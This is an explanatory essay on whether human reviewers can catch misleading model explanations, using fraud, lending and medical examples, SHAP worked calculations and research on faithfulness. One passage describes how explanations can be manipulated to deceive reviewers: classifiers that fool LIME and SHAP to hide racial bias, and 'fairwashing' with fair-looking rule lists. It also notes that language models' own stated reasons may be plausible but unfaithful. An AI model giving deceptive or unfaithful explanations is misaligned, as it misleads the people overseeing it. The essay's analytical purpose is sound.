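# Human review of model explanations in high-stakes automated decisions

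## Explanations, reviewers and the assumption that connects them

Many organisations use software to score payments, loan applications or medical scans, then have a person, the reviewer, check some of the results before the organisation acts on them. The reviewer sees the model's output and an explanation, which is the reason displayed for that output. Designers and regulators rely on this review to catch mistakes. Its success depends partly on whether reviewers can tell a sound explanation from a misleading one.

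Suppose a fraud model scores an online card payment at 0.60, where 0 means no risk and 1 means certain fraud. The system automatically approves payments with low scores and declines those with high scores. This score falls in between, so an analyst reviews the payment. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the information such an analyst has at a large online merchant: billing and delivery addresses, the items in the basket, the location of the internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The explanation appears below these details. For this payment, it has three lines: new device, +0.30; billing and delivery addresses differ, +0.20; account several years old, −0.05.

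The analyst can accept the payment, and the shop either gets paid or ships goods to a thief. The analyst can also reject it, perhaps turning away an honest customer, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may do more research or contact the customer. The senior colleague is much more likely to get it right but takes far longer.

### What the reviewer may see

The three lines on the payment screen are a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for how much it moved the output. Most people can't read raw attributions, so somebody has to make them readable. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed analysts only the six inputs, out of 111, that contributed most to the output, sorted by the size of their contribution. They replaced the internal variable names with plain descriptions, converted seconds to days, and coloured a line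 red if it pushed towards fraud and green if it pushed away.

For text and images, explanations often take the form of highlights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees "sneeze" and "headache" marked in the patient's history as evidence for the diagnosis, and "no fatigue" marked as evidence against it. On an image, the highlights form a heatmap over the regions that mattered. The colours usually represent an attribution, which is a number for each word or patch of pixels.

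A rule gives a condition rather than weights. For example, "if the device is new and the addresses differ, treat the payment as fraud" implies that other payments that meet the same condition should also be treated as fraud.

Written reasons are the text a language model writes to explain its answer, including any reasoning it writes before the answer. They now appear in fraud work, as in the system that *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes, where an AI agent looks up the transaction, the classifier's score with its attributions, the network of related accounts and some comparison cases, then returns a verdict with a rationale. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for catching fraudulent business deposits, also shows prose to fraud officers, but its language model puts another model's numbers into plain business language. The two kinds of text could look much the same on a screen,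 but an error in the second may come from either the other model's numbers or the language model's description of them.

Apart from written reasons, most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning a separate method computes them after the model has produced its output. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), for example, describes a payment-authorisation design in which one component uses the fraud probability to approve, reject or refer the payment, and another computes the attributions, which do not determine the decision. A fault in the explanation would not change the model's score and would affect only the person reading it.

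### LIME and SHAP in outline

LIME and SHAP are the two post-hoc methods that come up most often. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, treats the model as a sealed box and experiments on it. To explain the 0.60 it makes a large number of altered copies of the payment (Jesus and colleagues set the number at 5,000), gets the model's score for each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it fits a very simple model to those scores, typically a weighted sum of a few inputs. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

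$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the fraud model, *x* the payment, and *g* a candidate from the family *G* of simple models. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the scores of *f*, with the weighting *π* favouring copies close to *x*, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The method therefore trades accuracy against readability. It also aims to be right only in the neighbourhood of one case: a simple model that tracks the fraud model well around this payment may be useless for a payment of a different sort.

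SHAP shares the score out among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average score, which is what one would predict knowing nothing about the payment, and add one contribution per input until they reach the actual score. If the average is 0.15, the (invented) figures for our payment run:

0.15 + 0.30 (new device) + 0.20 (address mismatch) − 0.05 (account age) = 0.60

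The sum has to come out exactly. LIME's weights carry no such guarantee under its usual settings.

Where does the 0.30 come from? The effect of an input can depend on what one already knows. Say that learning about the new device first raises the expected score by 0.20, and learning about the address mismatch after that raises it by another 0.30. In the opposite order, the mismatch adds only 0.10 and the device then adds 0.40. SHAP averages over the orders, so the device gets (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30 and the mismatch gets (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. Account age takes off 0.05 whenever it comes. With more inputs there are more orders, and the general formula for input *i* is

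$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *v(S)* is the expected score given only the inputs in *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that are sums of this type, only this division meets all three of these conditions: the contributions add up to the score, an absent input has a contribution of zero, and an input's contribution never shrinks when the model changes so that the input's effect grows.

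Without the information about the device, the score in this example would have been 0.20, because the device adds 0.40 once the mismatch is known. An analyst could easily misread "plus 0.30" to mean that the score would have been 0.30.

### The assumption in four premises

Put this screen in front of a trained analyst, keep a record of what the analyst decides, and after a year there are thousands of reviewed cases. It is tempting to treat them as evidence about the model. The inference needs four premises:

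1. The explanation is faithful, which means that it describes what actually drove the model's output.
2. If it were not faithful, the reviewer would notice.
3. A reviewer who notices acts on it, by overriding the output or escalating the case.
4. The record of reviewed cases therefore shows how the model behaves.

Explanations are not always faithful, and hardly anyone in the field claims that they are, so the argument relies on reviewers to catch the bad ones. A long record without objections is good evidence that the explanations were sound, but only if reviewers notice bad explanations and act on them. Reviewers who don't notice would leave the same record whether or not the explanations were sound.

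The classic reason for optimism, given by Ribeiro and colleagues, is that people usually know the field already and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. A fraud analyst does know what thieves do with new devices, but that is knowledge about payments, not about whether the device affected this model's score. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that in practice users receive explanations whose correctness they cannot verify. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for signals and requires that the overseer be able to detect the relevant cues. Poor interfaces, too little time and wandering attention all make this harder. A more basic problem with a misleading explanation is that the screen may contain no cue at all.

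Even when reviewers notice a problem, they may not act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists several flawed assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have real authority to decide, that they have workable means of overriding the system, and that explainable AI improves oversight. According to the report, operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right.

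*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* gives a clear example of this inference from a stored record. In one case, the classifier scored a transaction at 0.677, the agent disagreed and called it legitimate, and a fixed rule sent the disagreement to a person. The paper claims that the stored transcript lets that person see "exactly which evidence the agent treated as decisive". The transcript preserves what the agent retrieved and wrote, but it does not establish that the evidence the agent cited decided its answer, which is premise 1 again. Official guidance makes more modest use of records. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists reasons in plain language, counts of overrides and audits of sampled decision logs among the features of good oversight, and warns that oversight is no "silver bullet".

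### Wrong output, flawed model, misleading explanation

"The reviewer caught a problem" can mean three different things. The model's output in this case may be wrong. The model may have a flaw that affects many cases. Or the explanation may be misleading, meaning that it gives its reader a false belief about the model or the merit of its output, whether or not anyone intended it to. The card payment can have any one of these problems without the other two.

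A sound model can produce a wrong output. The cardholder has bought a new phone and is sending her sister a birthday present. Her payment is legitimate, so scoring it as probable fraud is wrong. But if six in ten payments with this score are fraudulent, four in ten are not, and hers is one of the four. The explanation is also correct, because the device and the addresses did raise the score.

In another case, the payment really is fraudulent, but the model was trained on a month in which one gang used hundreds of new phones. It therefore gives new devices far too much weight and will wrongly flag payments from people who replace their phones. The output is right this time and the explanation faithfully shows the device at plus 0.30, so only the model is at fault. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar medical example, in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome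 in both the training and the validation data. A model that relies on ID numbers can still get many predictions right.

In the case of the misleading explanation, the payment is still fraudulent, but the model is now sound. A burst of tiny test payments on the card in the previous hour raised the score, which is an excellent reason for suspicion, but the explanation method attributes the score to the device and the addresses. The analyst correctly rejects the payment but comes away with a false idea of how the model works.

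A reviewer may see the same screen in all three cases, with a score of 0.60 and the same three lines of explanation. Each error requires a different check. Calling the cardholder reveals that the output is wrong. Comparing many payments reveals that the model gives the device too much weight. Testing the model itself reveals that the explanation attributes the score to the wrong factors.

The literature makes some of these distinctions, though in different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting a prediction from trusting a model. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) considers only individual decisions and sets aside auditing the model as a separate use. It argues that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) uses "misleading" only for a persuasive explanation of wrong advice, and calls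 an explanation failed when it puts the user off correct advice. Neither label fits the analyst who rightly rejects the fraud for a reason the model did not use.

### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The idea predates current AI and comes from research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two types of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the explanation does not mention the burst of test payments, so the analyst never opens the card history, which clearly shows them. In a commission error, people follow a wrong suggestion, as when the analyst rejects the birthday present although a note on the file records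 the customer's new phone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes both patterns.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of automation bias that bear directly on the premises. In the weak form, a reviewer follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is readily at hand, and so doesn't notice it. In the strong form, the reviewer has noticed the evidence but follows the machine instead of acting on it.

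A reviewer overrelies on a system by accepting a wrong output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs overreliance with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that people rarely overrely on purpose, and distinguishes reliance, which is conduct, from trust, which is an attitude. Legal texts tend to blur the tendency to overrely with overreliance itself. For example, the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the oversight rules of the EU's AI Act, describes automation bias as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

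*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, counting over-reliance only when a person first judges correctly and then switches to follow wrong advice. If the person's first judgement already agreed with the machine, nothing can be concluded about reliance. The test is fair for a laboratory, but it can't be applied in an ordinary fraud queue, because the analyst sees the score and the file together and records no first judgement.

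A convincing explanation can strengthen the bias. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation matches what the doctor already believes. That is overreliance under the broad definition, and a later check of outcomes can reveal it. The analyst who stopped the thief but believed the wrong reason accepted a correct output, so no count of overreliance will include that case under either the broad or the strict definition.

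## How an explanation can misdescribe the model

The analyst who rejected a real fraud for the wrong reason was shown an unfaithful explanation, so premise 1 was false for that payment. The usual methods can produce such explanations without any tampering, even when they work as designed. The problem is also easy to miss because people judge explanations by three standards that sound alike.

### Faithful, plausible and high in fidelity

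Premise 1 requires explanations to be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes the model's reasoning process. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) refers instead to the model's behaviour for a particular input, which is easier to test.

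An explanation is plausible if it seems a good reason to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Fidelity is a number. Use the explanation as a predictor, and count the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. For an explanation *E*, a model *B* and cases *x* drawn from a population *p*,

$$\text{fidelity}(E,B) = \Pr_{x \sim p}\,[\,E(x) = B(x)\,]$$

which is how Lakkaraju and Bastani define it in *How do I fool you?* (2020) when every disagreement counts as one error. Some papers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, but the two can come apart.

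A loan model might refuse anyone who has a past default or whose debts exceed half their income. For an applicant with a past default and small debts, "refused because of a past default" is a faithful and plausible explanation. But it predicts the model's decisions poorly across all applicants, because it misses everyone refused for debt alone. If they make up 20 in every 100 applicants, its fidelity is 80%.

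An explanation can be faithful to a model without being plausible. For the medical model that relied on patients' ID numbers, an explanation that named the ID number would be correct and could predict the model's outputs well, but any doctor would find it absurd.

An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component, trained on human-written reasons, that writes a reason for each of a model's decisions. It learns what a good reason sounds like, but nothing guarantees that the reason matches the model's grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees such an explanation with a prediction of reoffending, and say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is possibly the worst case.

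Better decisions by reviewers would not prove that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would make fewer mistakes even though the highlights did not describe how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. This conclusion is too strong for engineers who can experiment on the model, but it applies to reviewers who can see only what is on the screen.

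### Two answers from SHAP

SHAP's contributions always add up to the score, but that doesn't guarantee they describe the model faithfully. Calculating them requires the expected score given only some of the inputs, and there are two ways to calculate that. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a very small example.

Suppose two credit bureaus each report whether an applicant has a past default. Call the reports *x*₁ and *x*₂, with 1 for a default and 0 for none. The bureaus always agree, and half of all applicants have a default. The model uses only the first report, so its output equals *x*₁, where 1 means refuse and 0 means approve. It refuses an applicant whose reports are (1, 1). That output is 0.5 above the average of 0.5, and SHAP divides this difference between the two reports.

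To find the expected output when only *x*₂ is known, the software must fill in *x*₁. It can do this independently, by drawing *x*₁ from all applicants and ignoring *x*₂, in which case *x*₁ is 1 half the time and the expected output is 0.5. Or it can fill in *x*₁ from the data, by looking only at applicants whose *x*₂ is 1. All of them have *x*₁ = 1 as well, so the expected output is 1. The other values are the same either way:

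| Inputs known | Expected output, filled in independently | Expected output, filled in from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, and the Shapley formula gives each a weight of one half:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})]$$

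$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})]$$

Independent filling gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and filling in from the data gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Both calculations are correct. The values 0.5 and 0 show how changing each report affects the output, and changing the second report has no effect. The values 0.25 and 0.25 show how much an observer can learn about the output from each report. Either report is enough to determine the output, so they share the credit equally. A reviewer who sees 0.25 beside the second report and concludes that the model used it is wrong, even though the software made no mistake.

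A model that used only the second report would also get 0.25 and 0.25, so filling in from the data cannot show which report the model uses. Independent filling can, but only by giving the model inputs such as (1, 0), where the bureaus disagree about an applicant, and no such applicant exists. That is harmless for a model this simple, but a complicated model may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, and the explanation will then partly describe that behaviour. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the two methods a "catch-22".

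Janzing and colleagues favour independent filling. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the corresponding facts are related in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by filling in from the data and used independent filling as an approximation, so by Janzing and colleagues' argument the approximation describes the model better than the definition does. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they ran an experiment for each side.

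In one experiment, researchers trained a loan model on data from the lender LendingClub and ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value. They then set the top inputs to the average, one after another, and measured the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much further when the SHAP software had filled in missing inputs independently of the others than when it had used correlations in the data. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to find which 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and using the correlations identified more of the right genes. They also gave a mortality model four inputs, leaving out body mass index. When the software used the correlations, body mass index still received credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use. A reviewer checking a model needs to know how the model itself uses its inputs, but a SHAP chart has the same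 format whichever method the software used.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its numbers predict what happens when somebody changes the inputs, and if the model's training covered changes of that sort. For the two bureau reports, the second condition rules out (1, 0) and leaves only changes to both reports together. The two answers agree about those changes, since the numbers in each add up to 0.5, so the definition does not settle which answer is right.

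With independent filling, an input that the model never uses always gets a SHAP value of zero. But an input that the model does use can also get zero, as *Null importance* (2026) points out, because its contributions can cancel. For example, if the age of an account raises the expected fraud score by 0.10 when it comes first, and lowers it by 0.10 once the address mismatch is known, its SHAP value is zero and it will not appear on the analyst's screen. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives a case of the opposite error, in which an input has a positive value even though it is never needed to keep or change a prediction.

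### 98% fidelity and the wrong ground

The two bureau reports matched perfectly. Real inputs rarely do, but a strong correlation is enough to hide a model's ground completely. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one postal area and approves everyone else. The explanation is a rule: "refuse if the applicant has a past default." Here are 100 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Model | Rule in the explanation |
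|---|---|---|---|
| In the area, past default | 29 | Refuse | Refuse |
| In the area, no default | 1 | Refuse | Approve |
| Elsewhere, past default | 1 | Approve | Refuse |
| Elsewhere, no default | 69 | Approve | Approve |

The model and the rule agree on 29 + 69 = 98 applicants, so fidelity is 98%. The rule is also highly plausible, since a past default is a common reason to refuse a loan. A reviewer can find the default in the file of each of the 29 refused applicants who had one. But the default played no part in the decision, so clearing it would not have helped any of them, whereas moving house would have.

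Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. An explanation can be wrong more often than it disagrees with the model. In the postal example, the rule predicts the wrong output for 2 applicants in 100, but it does not give the true reason for any of the 30 refusals.

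The 98% figure also depends on who applies. If the bank opens in a city where 30% of applicants come from a refused area and, independently, 30% have a default, then 9% meet both conditions and 49% meet neither, so fidelity falls to 58% even though the model and the rule haven't changed.

Lakkaraju and Bastani based their account of misleading explanations on this principle. They divide inputs into those a user wants the model to use, those the user considers prohibited, and those the user doesn't care about. Their first theorem considers a wanted input and a prohibited input that are always equal. Because they are equal, an explanation that uses the wanted input has 100% fidelity to a model that uses the prohibited one.

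The paper's second theorem covers cases where the permitted inputs can nearly reconstruct the prohibited one. Suppose the best substitute model without prohibited inputs disagrees with the real model on 2% of applicants. The best explanation of any kind disagrees with the real model on 1%, and leaving prohibited inputs out of an explanation of the substitute adds another 1%. Then some explanation that mentions no prohibited inputs disagrees with the real model on at most 1% + 2 × 2% + 1% = 6% of applicants, which would satisfy a bank that required 90% fidelity.

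They call an explanation misleading when it leads a user to trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one. Their user study found that such explanations can greatly increase experts' trust. This definition doesn't cover every false belief an explanation can cause. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with using postal areas would trust the bank's model either way, but would still be wrong about why it refused 30 people.

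An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can also make the model look worse than it is. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern. The approximation's agreement with COMPAS therefore can't show whether COMPAS itself depends on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that it doesn't, beyond those correlations.

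### When methods disagree about one case

An obvious precaution against an unfaithful explanation is to get a second one from another method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed.

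Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite order. The methods seemed to agree more on which inputs were in the top five, but this dataset has only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement).

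Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen of them pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary preference, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. One interviewee described a loan refusal for which one method showed a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another showed it as a reason to approve. They would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The interviewee was judging the explanations by plausibility, but if the model had learned something odd about bankruptcies, the second explanation would be the faithful one, and its oddness would be a useful warning.

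Explanations can disagree without a method having failed. SHAP gave conflicting results for the two credit bureaus because it was used to answer two different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces a missing input, what the case is compared with and which altered copies count as close. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question. That seems right for a chart with no stated purpose. But the refused applicant's question, whether clearing the default would have changed the decision, has a definite answer, and an explanation that implies the wrong one is misleading whatever its assumptions.

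Recent measurements do not support trusting any single explanation method everywhere. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked SHAP and LIME on groups of models that predict about equally well. The average violation rate on its faithfulness check was 6% for both methods on California house prices, but 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME on wine quality. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), both methods fell below the threshold for high instability on a neural network trained on bank and home-equity credit data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found no method that was best in all conditions, and warns that choosing a method by reputation risks explanations that are "plausible-sounding but inaccurate". A fraud team would have to measure faithfulness on its own model, because a good result on house prices is little evidence that a method will be faithful to a fraud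 model.

Whether an explanation passes can depend on the test chosen. Two common tests are sufficiency, which keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same, and comprehensiveness, which removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. For example, a model might refuse any applicant who has a default or heavy debts. If an applicant has both and the explanation names only the default, the explanation passes on sufficiency, because the model still refuses when only the default is kept. It fails on comprehensiveness, because the model still refuses when the default is removed and the debts remain.

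Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and that each can also conflict with a third test, which measures how well the weights predict changes in the score. They infer that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation should tell its reader. Their example is the letter US lenders must send after refusing credit, which has to give the principal reasons. The letter's purpose settles some of these choices but not others. For the applicant with two grounds for refusal, a letter naming only the default would be true, but she could clear the default, reapply and be refused again.

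### Kinds of misleading explanation

Explanations mislead in at least four ways, and the remedy differs for each.

The explanation may be unfaithful because of the method's limits, as when the method assigns 0.25 to the credit report that the model doesn't use. Nobody intended the error, and a better method or a clearer label could remove it.

An explanation may be incomplete. The analysts in the study by Jesus and colleagues saw only six of 111 inputs, and the letter that names only the default leaves out the debts. Image heatmaps are an extreme case. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with two nearly identical heatmaps, one presented as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other as evidence for a flute. Each may correctly mark where the network found its evidence, but a heatmap doesn't show what the network did with that evidence.

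An explanation may be faithful to the model and still persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong output. For example, an analyst may read the true reasons a payment for a birthday present got a high score, find them convincing, and reject the payment. The analyst's false belief is about whether the score is right, so making the explanation more faithful would not prevent it.

Finally, somebody may have manipulated the explanation. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, list some motives: a company may want to hide that it uses an illegal criterion, protect its trade secrets or sell more products. The explanation may omit an input, misstate an input's weight or include an invented reason.

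Post-hoc methods are open to manipulation partly because they rely on altered copies of a case. Many of these copies resemble no real applicant, and a model may behave differently on them than on real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a classifier with extreme racial bias can therefore receive explanations that look innocuous. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the COMPAS data in *SHLIME* and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP reveal hidden bias considerably better than either method alone.

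The postal example relies on the other property, that many different explanations can match a model's outputs almost equally well. Whoever picks the explanation can therefore pick a flattering one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice and defined it as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. They found rule lists with high fidelity to an unfair model that looked considerably fairer than the model. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) showed that such explanations continue to fit new cases and can carry over to other models, which makes fairwashing harder to detect. They propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity explanations. If that range is wide, a fair-looking explanation is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

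Schneider and colleagues prove that an outsider can sometimes detect manipulation from the decisions and explanations alone. If two cases differ only in an input that the explanations leave out, but receive different decisions, the difference exposes the omission. In the postal example, an auditor could compare the one applicant who was refused despite having no default with an approved applicant who matches him in everything except address, though the data may contain no such match. Schneider and colleagues also prove that someone without knowledge of the field cannot detect every false report, however many cases they see, if the falsehood is consistent.

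### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin proposes that people stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can read directly. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. This argument holds for a second model that stands in for the whole of the first, but it is weaker for an explanation of a single case, which can be right without reproducing everything else the model does.

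Rudin's practical argument is stronger. She compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model that fits in one sentence: predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise predict none. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can check every step of the short model and see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to read the models led to larger gains because it revealed errors in the data. She suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model where a readable one performs equally well.

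Rudin acknowledges that readable models take expertise and computing time to build, and that a company can't easily charge for a rule anyone can copy. Her claim of equal accuracy is best supported for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of priors. For images, she claims only that some forms of readability are possible without losing accuracy. The written reasons that language models give can also be unfaithful, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* shows that researchers are now trying to build readability into these models too.

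Jacovi and Goldberg object that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Researchers had assumed that attention weights, which show how strongly a language model connects each word with the others, were a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. The objection has little force against a one-sentence rule, which a person can carry out by hand. It matters more for models that are only partly readable. For example, a short fraud rule may include a line such as "device reputation below 40", where the score comes from another company's opaque model. The analyst must then trust an explanation of that score.

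A readable model can also be bad. Suppose the bank replaces its postal model with the rule about past defaults, so the explanation is now perfectly faithful. Of the 30 applicants the bank refuses, 29 still come from the same postal area.

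## What a reviewer can infer from one explanation

Suppose one bank keeps the postal model and another uses the rule about past defaults. A man who lives in the refused area and has a past default applies to both banks, and both refuse him. A reviewer at each bank sees the same explanation, "refused because of a past default", but it is faithful only at the bank that uses the default rule.

Neither reviewer can tell which model produced the refusal, because the output, the explanation and the file are identical. Any reason for doubt at one bank would be equally good at the other. A more careful reviewer would read the file more closely, find the default and become more confident. Premise 2, that a reviewer would notice an unfaithful explanation, is false here even though the reviewer has done nothing wrong.

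The reviewer may still have good reason to believe the explanation, for example if the bank's engineers tested the explanation method on this model last month. In that case, the evidence comes from the engineers' test, and the reviewer's approval adds nothing to it.

### Telling the two models apart

The most direct check is to delete the default from the man's application and run the model again. The default rule would then approve him, while the postal model would still refuse him. One run is enough because there are only two candidates. With more candidates, one run can mislead, because deleting the default would not change the refusal for the applicant with both a default and heavy debts.

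*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a similar check for written explanations, in which researchers compare the change in the output with the stated reasoning. The conclusions can vary across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). To run such tests, a reviewer needs access to the model, and some review tools provide it.

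Other cases can also reveal the difference between the two models. Their decisions differ for only two applicants in 100, so a reviewer who checks 50 random applicants has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no such case. If the bank displays the same rule for everyone, refusing an applicant with no default contradicts that rule. But a method that computes a new explanation for each case might attribute the refusal to something else in the applicant's file, such as a short credit history, and the reviewer would again see nothing odd.

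A reviewer with access to the internals could check an explanation of the postal model at once, because that model fits on one line. A large neural network is much harder to read. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input could differ only in their internals. Jacovi and Goldberg find that some tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, which rules out this case. The assumption does little harm in lending, since both models would give each applicant the same decision.

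### Can an expert spot a bad reason?

Reviewers who know their field can sometimes recognize a bad reason in an explanation. A doctor who sees a patient's ID number given as the main ground for a diagnosis is right to stop, but knows only that something is wrong. The model may really use ID numbers, or the model may be sound and the explanation faulty. Finding out which requires checks on the model itself.

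Expertise doesn't help with the past default, because knowing about credit makes the false explanation more convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that readers judge the steps in an explanation by how closely they match the steps they already think are correct, whether or not the model is correct. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a faithful explanation will look plausible if the model's own reasoning is plausible. An expert's sense of what is plausible is therefore a good guide only when the model reasons much as the expert does, and the bank most needs a check when it doesn't. That sense also differs between experts, because plausibility depends on each user's knowledge and biases, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022)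 notes.

An expert may also reject a faithful explanation because it looks odd. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, used models that detect fake hotel reviews. The models were right almost 90% of the time, against about 60% for people. Based on the highlights in one review, the model seemed to treat the words "My" and "family" as signs of a fake. Arora and colleagues suggest that writers of fake reviews may tend to mention things outside the hotel instead of details about it. If so, a hotel manager who dismissed the highlights because real families often stay in hotels would be rejecting a correct account of a model that detects fakes far better than people do.

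A reviewer who relies on noticing odd reasons may find fewer of them when a language model writes the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models learn to produce humanlike text, so the reasons they give for their own answers are plausible by default.

### Why single cases do not add up

Simple counting suggests that even the many explanations a reviewer sees over a year don't give a good picture of the model. A model with ten yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of applicant. A perfect explanation would give the output for one applicant and correctly show what the output would be if any one input changed. It would cover 11 kinds of applicant, and the model could do anything with the other 1,013. With 30 inputs there are over a billion kinds, and covering them all would take at least 34.6 million perfect explanations.

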